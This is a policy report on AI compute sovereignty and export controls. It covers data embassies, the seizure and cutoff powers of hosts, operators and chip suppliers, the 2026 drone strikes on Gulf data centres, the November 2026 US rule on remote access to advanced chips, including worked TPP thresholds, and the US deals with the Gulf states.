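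The third premise is false for most of the investment whose operator Richardson and colleagues could identify, because the operator's home state could order it to stop operating. A domestic operator removes that risk but still needs chips. The researchers found American-designed GPUs in every AI project whose GPUs were publicly known. If the supplier state stops exports, the cutoff takes effect slowly because installed chips keep working, but the host country cannot expand its data centres or replace failed parts until it finds another supplier.

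A country can host a lot of compute but rely on very little of it, because the chips serve foreign customers. Its own companies may depend on models that run abroad. In June 2026, foreign users of Anthropic's models lost access regardless of how many data centres their countries had.

Woodward and Rogoyski think that most states can realistically control only inference, their data and the rules for using AI, because training at the frontier costs too much. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make controlling inference fairly cheap. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its 2,800 gigabytes of weights would fit in the memory of 35 H100s, though users' data would require more chips. Neither China nor the United States could withdraw a copy that a country already runs on its own machines,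 but China could restrict the release of later versions.

A country that builds data centres at home therefore gains a veto over what happens in them and a stock of chips that will work for several years. For full compute sovereignty, it would also need its own operator, a reserved share of the capacity, a model that nobody can withdraw and a second source of chips.

Companies have an interest in blurring these differences. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies now sell "sovereign" data centres, clouds and models to governments. The paper borrows four meanings of sovereignty from the political scientist Stephen Krasner: control over what crosses the border, effective authority at home, freedom from outside authority, and recognition by other states. An American company's data centre in Berlin could give Germany sovereignty in the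 first sense by keeping German data inside the country, but not in the third if an American court could still demand the data.

### Data embassies

Some host countries agree to let another country's law govern a facility or the data in it, an arrangement called a data embassy. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first treaty of this kind in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of essential state records in a Luxembourg government data centre so that the state could keep functioning if an invader or a cyberattack disabled its servers at home. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian area without permission. The protection resembles that of a diplomatic mission, but the two countries created it by separate treaty because the rules on diplomatic missions were not written for servers.

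Bahrain extended the idea to commercial customers in 2018, with legislation that lets the law of a foreign customer's home country govern the data that customer stores in Bahrain. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that offered three versions. A foreign government could have a data centre for its own use, an operator could run one under a foreign country's law, or individual customers of an ordinary provider could choose to have foreign law govern their data.

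A host that wants to export compute gives up the right to read the data or direct the machines in order to lower its sovereignty premium, and hopes to gain customers who would otherwise stay away. But it still supplies the electricity and controls the road to the site, so customers have to trust it to keep its promise in a crisis. Estonia took little risk, because its data embassy holds copies of records that it also has at home. An AI developer with a large part of its compute on one foreign campus would have nowhere to move the work if the host broke that promise.

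In a data embassy, the supplier state's export law still applies to the chips, and the operator still answers to its home government. That government has more control if its law also governs the facility.

### Three orders at once

Suppose a company from Caldria runs a data centre in Veldia for a foreign AI developer, using chips from a third country. In a crisis, Veldia's government orders the company to give all the chips to its army. Caldria orders the company to keep serving the developer and give the army nothing. The country that supplied the chips orders it to shut the site down.

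The company can act first, because engineers at its headquarters can lock accounts and turn off machines within minutes of a decision. It will be reluctant to defy Caldria, where its managers and most of its assets are, but it also needs the supplier state's next chips. If it ignores Veldia, its technicians there could go to prison.

Suppose the company obeys Caldria and locks the army out. Veldia sends in the police, who control the building and its power supply within hours. They now have tens of thousands of chips, but they don't have the passwords, and the developer's data are encrypted. The developer's work stops too, because the company still has the passwords but has lost the building. Caldria, the supplier state, gets the shutdown it ordered without taking any further action.

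| Party | Strongest move | Likely speed | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Cut the power, seize the building | Hours | Read encrypted data or run the operator's systems |
| Operator, on its home state's orders | Lock accounts, turn off machines | Minutes after the decision | Get the hardware out |
| Supplier state | Refuse new chips, parts and software support | Months to years | Turn off chips already in place |
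| Customer | Delete or copy its data, stop paying | Minutes for data, months for a lawsuit | Keep the site running |

The speeds are rough estimates based on how the technology works, and deciding to act could take much longer than acting. Microsoft resisted for years, whereas Anthropic complied quickly. The supplier state could also act much faster if chips had a remote lock, or if it could order the operator to turn them off.

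Any of the first three parties can stop most of the work at the site, but keeping it running takes all of them, which favours whoever wants the machines off. Veldia could improve its position by having its own engineers run the site from the start and by storing spare parts. Even then, the site it took over would lose value quickly. Yew and colleagues compare deals for sovereign AI with the concessions that gave Western companies exclusive rights to oil land in the Middle East, before governments there nationalised the industry. A state that took over an oil field could produce from it for decades, but Veldia's chips would be nearly worthless after about five years, and it would have to ask the supplier state for new ones.

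Using any of these powers would also make others less willing to rely on the country that used it. Other tenants would leave Veldia after a seizure, and other hosts would avoid Caldria's companies after a cut-off. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation, where the United States could deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

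### Stolen models and sabotage

Thieves and saboteurs can do harm without any legal claim. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* names China and Russia as the likeliest state attackers of Western AI data centres. The most valuable thing to steal is probably a model's weights, which are tiny compared with the building that holds them. A model the size of Kimi K3 would fit on a portable drive, and an ordinary 10-gigabit connection could carry it away in under 40 minutes:

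2.8 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second ≈ 2,240 seconds

The victim might not notice, because it would still have its own copy.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats sites that develop new models, including those that run inference for research, as the most sensitive. These sites hold unfinished models and research code. But a site that only runs models for users also needs a complete copy of each model's weights, so moving only inference abroad does little to protect a finished model.

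Attackers can hack a data centre remotely wherever it is, but a foreign site carries additional risks. The host country's intelligence service may be able to pressure local staff, and the country's laws may let its government demand data or changes to how the site operates. An attacker can also rent space in the same building. Lawfare warns that a company that chooses a data centre in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur on price alone could lose far more in stolen intellectual property than it saves, and recommends that AI companies find out who else rents space in the building. Encrypting a model's weights everywhere except inside the chip makes theft harder, but someone who controls the building has time to look for flaws.

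A saboteur who alters a model's training data or the software that runs it could make the model unreliable without setting off an alarm. Damage to electrical transformers or cooling systems is easier to notice because it takes a whole cluster offline at once.

Brookings also warns that host governments could use American dependence on their data centres as leverage in a dispute. Most AI compute is in the United States, so no host could gain such leverage over the country as a whole today. A developer with most of its capacity on one foreign campus would be more exposed. The paper, the first in a planned series, does not estimate how likely any of these events are. So far, the best evidence of harm to data centres abroad comes from open attacks.

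### The strikes on the Gulf in 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and another damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby. Amazon confirmed this, according to Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage. Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* describes the attack in the Emirates as the first military action to disrupt a big American technology company's data centre. Banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps in the region stopped working properly.

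Later events are less certain. Reuters reported that drone activity caused a second disruption in Bahrain in late March, but Amazon's public status page listed no new incident, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026) reports that on 1 April Iranian missiles started fires at the Bahraini headquarters of the telecoms company Batelco, where Amazon has equipment. The next day Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). DataCenterNews reports that authorities in Dubai denied the Oracle strike, so it is not an established attack.

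On 3 April a Revolutionary Guards general published a video with satellite images of the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. He threatened to strike the campus if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

The damage was much worse than early accounts of more than 24 hours' disruption suggested. The software company MongoDB, an Amazon customer, reported in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that its customers' databases in Bahrain could not be run, moved or restored from backup there. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of its three Emirati availability zones, which are groups of data centres meant to fail independently. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon's whole Bahrain region was also effectively offline. Most customers had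 resumed work in other regions, using backups or data that were still accessible. Amazon was replacing the equipment but gave no completion date.

Separate zones protect customers well against a fire or power cut at one site, but much less against an enemy who chooses the targets. The drones disrupted two of the three Emirati zones at once, and the customers who recovered had copies in other countries. An AI developer could copy its weights abroad just as easily, but it would also need tens of thousands of spare chips there, which few companies have during a shortage.

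Iran justified the attacks by accusing the companies of helping the American military. An operator's nationality can therefore make a data centre a target in a war that the host country did not start. But local ownership does not guarantee safety. According to The Express Tribune (2026), channels linked to the Revolutionary Guards circulated a list of 18 companies as potential targets, including the Emirati company G42.

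A large AI site would be a more expensive loss than the Amazon sites, which were ordinary cloud data centres. The first two Stargate buildings could power about 90,000 chips, which would cost about $4 billion at $46,000 each. A long-range drone costs tens of thousands of dollars. The risk may already be affecting customers. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reports that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the Abu Dhabi campus in September, though its sources did not give a reason.

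The Emirates are considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, as well as the smaller, scattered sites already reported. Brookings doubts that reinforced buildings and air defences can reliably stop a long campaign by cheap drones, which could also attack the power supply. Scattered sites would limit the loss from any one strike, but each would need its own defences. A training run split between them would also depend on very fast links, which an enemy could cut.

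## When renting a chip counts as exporting it

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that American law barred from buying Nvidia's best chips could rent the same chips in Norway or Malaysia. An operator bought them, installed them in a permitted country and gave the Chinese customer a login. Since 19 November 2026, new rentals of this kind above a certain size have required an American licence, wherever the data centre is. The United States, which used to influence foreign data centres mainly by refusing to sell them more chips, now also claims a say in who may use the chips they already have.

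### How American law follows a chip abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, enforces the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations list controlled goods, software and technology, and set out which destinations, users and uses require a licence. They cover three kinds of transaction. An export sends an item out of the United States. A re-export sends it from one foreign country to another, so a distributor in Singapore may need a US licence to sell a server to a buyer in Thailand. An in-country transfer changes who uses the item, or what it is used for, within one foreign country.

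Many AI chips reach their customers without entering the United States, since TSMC makes them in Taiwan and other companies build them into servers elsewhere. The foreign direct product rule brings these chips under American law. It covers foreign-made items that are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant that depends on American equipment, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. BIS has widened the rule over time. In December 2024, it claimed jurisdiction over more foreign-made items and added eight categories of controlled goods, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

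Some controls depend on who owns the buyer. Even before November 2026, an exporter needed a licence to deliver advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, including a subsidiary in another country. ByteDance could not buy Nvidia's best chips for its own data centre in Malaysia unless the exporter had a licence, but it could rent them from another company there.

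Diversion is the illegal way around these controls. Generally, a buyer in a permitted country orders chips and passes them on to someone who could not have got a licence, a deception that renting chips did not require.

### Why renting was not an export

The regulations define an export as sending an item out of the United States, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country, or handing over control of certain spacecraft. *Does letting someone use a GPU over the network count* (Hamamoto, 2026) shows that renting out a chip does none of these things. A customer in Shenzhen who runs a program on a chip in Johor receives the results, but the chip stays in Johor and the customer learns nothing about how to make one.

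BIS confirmed this reading in an advisory opinion in January 2009, almost 14 years before it first restricted AI chips. It reasoned that a company providing computing capacity ships nothing to the user, so the service falls outside the regulations and the company does not have to ask for the user's nationality. BIS took the same position in 2011 and 2014. A provider could still break the law if it knew it was helping someone build missiles, chemical weapons or biological weapons, but that exception did not mention AI.

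Cloud companies designed their compliance checks around these opinions. In October 2023 someone asked BIS whether the opinions undermined its new chip controls. BIS replied that it was concerned about Chinese use of rented computing and was considering what to do, but it did not withdraw the opinions. The law firm Wiley's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the November rule greatly narrows the old position but does not entirely reverse it.

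### Three years of changing controls

The first controls, issued on 7 October 2022, restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them to China. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits and based them on a new measure of a chip's computing power, total processing performance.

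In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published rules for the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Norway, could buy chips with few restrictions.
- Most other countries, including India, Malaysia, Brazil and the Gulf states, each had a cap of about 50,000 H100s in total through 2027. Small orders did not count towards it, and companies that met security standards could apply to exceed it.
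- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost entirely shut out.

Under the rule, an approved cloud company from the top tier could also place no more than 7% of its computing power in any one middle-tier country. For the first time, BIS also controlled exports of the weights of some advanced models.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and allied governments had protested, and that for the next 18 months companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied.

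The government restricted sales of the H20 to China, then partly freed them. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy further. BIS began to review applications to sell China chips of about the H200's class case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The rule's conditions limit sales of each product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to American customers. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own users to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The government therefore treated remote access as a risk in licensing sales to China ten months before it did so for data centres elsewhere.

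### The November rule, test by test

The new rule is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and its main provision is 15 CFR 744.24. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

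The provision covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer the covered items if the transaction meets all of the following tests.

The company must have **knowledge** that the chips will go to a data centre that serves the customers described below. Under American export law, a company has knowledge if it is aware of a high probability that this will happen, or if it deliberately avoids finding out. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns them indirectly.

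The rule applies only if the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country of Group D:5, the BIS list of countries under American arms embargoes. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 of them, including China, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The rule covers data centres "wherever located", although Johnson describes it as applying to data centres in those countries. It also covers "direct or indirect access", so supplying capacity to a Chinese company through a reseller in Singapore still requires a licence.

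**Volume.** The data centre must provide these customers with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Linked data centres count as one. According to Morrison Foerster, sites are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

BIS does not require a licence for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which videos a social network plays next. Its reason is that they "do not pose the same national security threat".

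BIS decides applications case by case. The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts does not apply, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign-made system.

If the knowledge test applied only to the original sale, an operator could buy chips for a European bank and rent them to a Chinese developer a year later without a licence. The rule therefore treats such a change of use as a new transfer, and the owner or operator needs a licence for it even if somebody else imported the chips.

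Data centres that already provided this much compute to such customers before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". Withholding future chips was probably chosen as the penalty because a charge of illegal transfer might fail in court. If the use of the chips has not changed, it is hard to say what transfer has taken place. Morrison Foerster also calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deployments for Chinese customers contestable, and the opinions of 2009 to 2014 give operators good grounds to dispute them.

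### How many chips make 12 million

Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Multiplying by the bit length makes speeds in different number formats comparable, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the precision of its numbers has the same TPP. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts. Data-sheet speeds that rely on skipping zeros are excluded.

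An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

and the number of H100s at the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 60,000. A data centre with 200 of them has a total TPP of 12 million, and adding one more takes it over the threshold.

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bits | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
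|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 9,000 | 4 | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 201 |

Three standard racks of 72 GB300s each are enough to reach the new threshold. The Diffusion Rule's cap for a whole country was 790 million TPP, about 66 times the threshold. However, that cap limited what a country could import from any seller, while the new threshold applies to what one site or linked group provides to certain customers.

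BIS writes that the rule addresses computing power "that can be used for training or running" advanced models. The threshold is very low for frontier training, since 758 H100s running at peak speed would need more than ten years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that went into Grok 4. But they could run a frontier model. Kimi K3 needs the memory of at least 35 H100s, so 758 could hold up to 21 copies. They could also be used to adapt an existing model or train a smaller one.

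A low threshold makes it harder to avoid the licence requirement by splitting up a large cluster. Tencent could rent 6,000 GB300s without a licence only by using 30 unlinked sites with 200 chips each, and it could not train one large model across them without connecting them. Inference is easier to divide, because each site can answer its own users. If a Chinese company rented small amounts from 30 unrelated providers and divided its users' questions among them, it is unclear whether the sites would count as "linked". Morrison Foerster expects companies to comment on how BIS should add up linked sites.

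The threshold will also become stricter even if the rule doesn't change. It is fixed in TPP, so a Chinese customer will be able to rent fewer chips freely with each faster generation. The move from the H100 to the GB300 has already cut the number by almost three-quarters.

### Licences for five more countries

Under a separate part of the rule, companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries, whoever the final customer is. BIS cites "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

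Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions, which Stan says it must do monthly. Microsoft can therefore keep importing chips into Malaysia, while a Malaysian or British competitor has to apply for a licence and wait. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs $178 million for a 100-megawatt site, so the licence requirement could push business towards American operators even if BIS grants every application.

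The exemption covers only the destination. An American operator in Malaysia still needs a licence to provide a Chinese customer with more than 12 million TPP. Conversely, a Singaporean operator that serves only Singaporean hospitals needs a licence to import the chips.

BIS also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its tiers, caps and controls on model weights. It restored the earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, including the Gulf states, Kazakhstan and Armenia, so those countries are still subject to licensing. It kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. Another change gives factories and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a design is not a controlled AI chip, which makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad.

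### The Nscale leases under the rule

Nscale's reported leases to Chinese companies show how the tests combine. Nscale's parent is English, so it cannot use the exemption for American companies.

| Arrangement | Total TPP | Multiple of threshold | Licence to bring the chips in | Licence to serve the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale for Tencent, Indonesia: 6,000 GB300s | 360 million | 30 | Yes | Yes, unless the use is exempt |
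| Nscale for ByteDance through Spring, Norway: 2,304 B200s | 83 million | 7 | No | Yes, by 17 February 2027, unless the use is exempt |
| Oracle for Tencent, South-East Asia: about 100,000 chips | 1.6 billion if they only match H100s | 130 | No, if the exporter reports | Yes, unless the use is exempt |

For the Indonesian site, Nscale or its supplier would need permission both to send the chips to Indonesia and to let Tencent use them. If BIS approved the shipment but not Tencent's use, Nscale could keep the chips and look for another tenant. Finding one would be easy during a shortage but could be expensive if rents had fallen.

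The chips are already in Norway, which is not on the list of five countries, so their legal position depends on the customer. The Financial Times found that the Singaporean company Spring buys the capacity for ByteDance. If so, ByteDance has indirect access, which meets the headquarters test. Nscale would have trouble claiming it didn't know about the connection now that it has been published.

ByteDance may qualify for an exemption because TikTok is a recommender system. The Norwegian chips are exempt if they are used only to recommend videos, but probably not if they also train or run ByteDance's language models. The same hardware can do both, sometimes on the same day, so Nscale would need to know what ByteDance's software is doing.

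ByteDance's leases in Iceland need the same assessment as the Norwegian lease. Nscale has only held talks with Alibaba, so any lease for Alibaba would come after the rule and have no 90-day period.

### Should access count as shipment?

The case for the rule has three steps:

1. Chip controls exist to keep computing power from Chinese AI developers whose work could strengthen China's armed forces.
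2. A customer who rents a chip gets the same computing power as one who owns it.
3. Controls that stop sales but allow rentals therefore fail at their purpose.

BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". In the US House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, describes remote access as a loophole that China had exploited for years.

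The second step is true while the lease lasts. A company that trains a model on rented chips can download the weights and keep them after the lease ends. But an operator can cut off a customer in minutes. A chip in Norway would be useless to the Chinese army once Norway or the operator disconnected it, while one in Shanghai would keep working for years. Renting is therefore about as risky as selling if the worry is a model a Chinese company trains now, but much less risky if the worry is computing power in a future war.

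The rule partly accounts for this difference by treating rentals more leniently than sales. It doesn't apply to rentals below 12 million TPP or to recommender systems, whereas shipping even one controlled chip to China requires a licence. BIS also promises to consider rentals case by case, while its January policy kept a presumption of refusal for direct sales to China of chips much better than the H200. A Chinese company therefore still has a better chance of renting GB300s than of buying them.

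Nobody knows how much remote access could add to China's supply of advanced compute. Hamamoto discusses a widely repeated estimate of about 60%, which is the bottom of a range whose top is more than ten times higher. A different assumption about American licensing raises the estimated increase to roughly four times the supply.

#### Reach beyond American territory

The Norwegian lease involves a British operator, a Singaporean intermediary and a Chinese user. It requires American permission even if no American company is a party to it. Hamamoto finds that Japanese law has the same gap that American law had, because it defines goods as movable property and a rented server does not move. An operator in Japan may therefore need an American licence for a service that Japanese law lets it sell without one.

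Defenders can reply that operators accept American conditions when they buy American chips, as companies that re-export American goods have done for decades. This is convincing for chips bought after 19 November but weaker for older ones. Their owners bought them when BIS's published position was that renting needed no licence, and ninety days gives them little time to renegotiate a five-year lease.

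#### The cost of checking customers

Operators that never had to ask about nationality must now trace who owns their customers. This is little work relative to the size of the contracts. Tencent reportedly pays Oracle $1.60 per chip-hour. At that price, 758 H100s would bring in about $10.6 million a year, and an operator usually knows who is behind a bill of that size. Operators don't have to investigate customers below the threshold, such as a student paying by credit card.

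Chains of resellers are harder to check. Each company may know only the next one in the chain, and several small contracts could lead to the same Chinese parent. The operator would have to demand information from companies it has no contract with, and even a law-abiding customer may object to revealing its own customers. Large cloud companies already have departments for this work, but a new operator in Kazakhstan would have to build one.

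#### A gift to Chinese suppliers

Chinese customers that cannot rent Nvidia chips will buy more from Huawei and other domestic makers, and the extra sales will help pay for better chips. In the short run, Huawei's chips provide too little compute to replace what these customers lose. This objection to rental restrictions is stronger in the long run, because each new restriction gives Chinese companies more reason to do without American chips.

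Under the January policy, the American government is prepared to let Chinese companies own H200s, partly to keep them dependent on American technology. It has now made it harder for them to rent chips abroad, even though renting would also keep them dependent and would allow their access to be cut off from outside China. The rental rule covers H200s as well as the far more powerful GB300, so the difference in power between the two chips doesn't reconcile the policies. A set of 758 H200s exceeds the rule's threshold, just as 758 H100s do.

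#### Weak enforcement

A licence requirement has little effect if violations go unnoticed. American officials have no automatic right to enter a data centre in Iceland, and they cannot tell from outside whether its chips are ranking videos or training a language model. The operator can often tell more from patterns of use, but it has a financial incentive to accept what its customer says. Because recommender systems are exempt, both can plausibly claim that the chips are being used for one.

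Rentals are in some ways easier to investigate than smuggling. Smuggled chips disappear, but a data centre stays in one place and depends on power contracts and network links, and its operator sends invoices. The threat of losing access to future chips may also deter the operator without a court case. To put pressure on governments that tolerate evasion, BIS is considering import restrictions, stricter licensing and a lower status for their countries in the American export control system, as well as sanctions on the companies involved.

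The rule will probably work best against large, long leases with established operators, the arrangements that matter most to Chinese developers, because such leases are hard to hide and the operators have much to lose. The rule will work less well against scattered inference through intermediaries.

### The bill that would put it in statute

To close the gap, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by voice vote in September 2024 and a new version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The first version never left the Senate's banking committee, and the second was still there when Hamamoto updated the account in October.

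The bill creates a separate category, "remote access", without changing the definition of "export". Remote access covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from somewhere else, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could seriously threaten national security. BIS could then regulate the service itself, including the company that provides it. The November rule works indirectly, by regulating what happens to the chips. Under the bill, BIS could regulate an operator that had served the same Chinese customer since before the rule without finding that a transfer had occurred.

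The House text of the bill is also broader in one respect, because it applies to any foreign person and names no countries. A Senate version, which covers only persons from countries of concern and would expire after ten years, has made no progress. Nobody spoke against the bill on the House floor in either Congress, so its failure so far is not evidence of organised opposition.

Neither text clearly deals with chips inside the United States. The November rule concerns overseas data centres. The 2024 bill would have applied wherever the item was, but the House dropped those words in 2026. A Chinese company might therefore need a licence to rent capacity in Johor but not to rent the same capacity in Virginia. The American government would at least have full legal authority over the operator in Virginia, which it lacks over one in Johor.

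A later administration could withdraw the November rule as easily as this one withdrew the Diffusion Rule. Supporters of the bill therefore still have reason to pursue it, and operators have reason to hesitate before permanently dropping their Chinese customers.

### Malaysia and Singapore respond

Malaysia has a lot at stake. Data centres and cloud computing made up RM123.5 billion, or 35.2%, of the investments its government approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). The country has 117 approved data centre projects with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, far more than it has built.

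AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centres should comply and that the new rules would give investors clear direction. He did not contest the American claim to authority, but planned to ask the United States how licensing would work for operators that serve third parties. He said he had seen no evidence that tenants in Malaysia had re-exported chips illegally, and that anyone alleging it should produce the shipping documents. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports that others in the country wanted practical help with applications.

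On 24 November BIS added the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its trade blacklist because it considered the risk of diversion significant. Megaspeed has denied that it was used to get around export controls. Before any court had ruled on the allegations, Malaysia's trade ministry helped carry out the American decision by having its investment agency tell data centres in the country not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven.

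Investors have become choosier. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects that depend on Chinese customers, or have no clear way to comply, could struggle to find funding. A former manager of a Malaysian project, speaking anonymously from Shanghai, guessed that up to half of South-East Asia's signed future capacity might never be built. Some of that capacity may have been speculative anyway. The same source said operators had reserved more electricity than they needed, about half of it for Chinese clients, to fix the price early. The rule lowers L, the term in the export capacity formula for the amount that foreigners may legally use, but Malaysia would lose little from cancelling data centres that nobody was going to fill.

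Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that his government could help the United States check how companies use advanced chips in Singapore, and would act against any company that used the country to evade export controls (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). He expected the effect to be manageable because most chips recorded as sales to Singapore only pass through it (CNA, 2026, *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*). The effect may be manageable for Singapore's own data centres, but officials who look for diversion also worry about chips that pass through.

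*S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. By 18 November, Singapore and the US had agreed to follow up on arrangements for this access, according to *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (CNA, 2026). Singapore can offer inspections and prosecutions in return for easier licences, and the other four countries could try to negotiate something similar.

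## Bargains between chip suppliers and host countries

Singapore's offer of inspections in return for easier licences follows a pattern that the Gulf states set in 2025. The United States can supply chips, and a host country can offer land, electricity, investment and a promise to check who uses the machines. Governments can make such exchanges through a bilateral deal, in which the supplier and one host agree on terms, or through a club, in which several governments adopt common terms and treat each other better than outsiders. Both count as compute regimes because more than one state takes part.

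Bilateral deals suit a supplier that wants different things from different hosts. It can ask a rich country for investment and a suspected smuggling hub for inspections. But each deal takes work. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that American officials spent a year in intensive AI talks with the Emirates before the agreements of May 2025, and doubts that they could do the same for dozens of countries. A club saves some of that effort, and its members can object if one of them wants to change the rules. But the terms have to suit every member, so clubs tend to promise less.

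### The Gulf deals

During President Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the Emirates reached a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Press reports put the number at 500,000 a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres in the country. The Emirates had already promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. They also agreed to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. At 2.2 kilowatts and $46,000 per chip, the full 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would need about $105 billion worth of chips, and the matching American sites would need the same amount.

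Deliveries started slowly. By late 2025 Microsoft had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the Emirates and licences to add the equivalent of 60,400 more. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip with a TPP of 4,992, so if the licences counted in TPP, they covered only about 5,000 GB300s. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each on 19 November 2025. Neither government publishes a running total of the chips that have arrived.

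In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the Emirates into Country Group A:5, the countries its export rules treat most favourably. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the Emirates are the only member of the group outside the multilateral export control regimes. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group. For AI chips, the benefit extends only to the Emirati government and a list of approved companies. Freifeld names G42, its subsidiary Core42 and the local operations of American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) calls this an entity-specific approval framework.

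Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that the rule widens access to licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship without an individual application if the exporter meets certain conditions. The underlying licence requirement remains, although news reports described the chips as licence-free. The difference hardly matters to G42 day to day, but BIS can withdraw an exception more easily than it could impose a new control.

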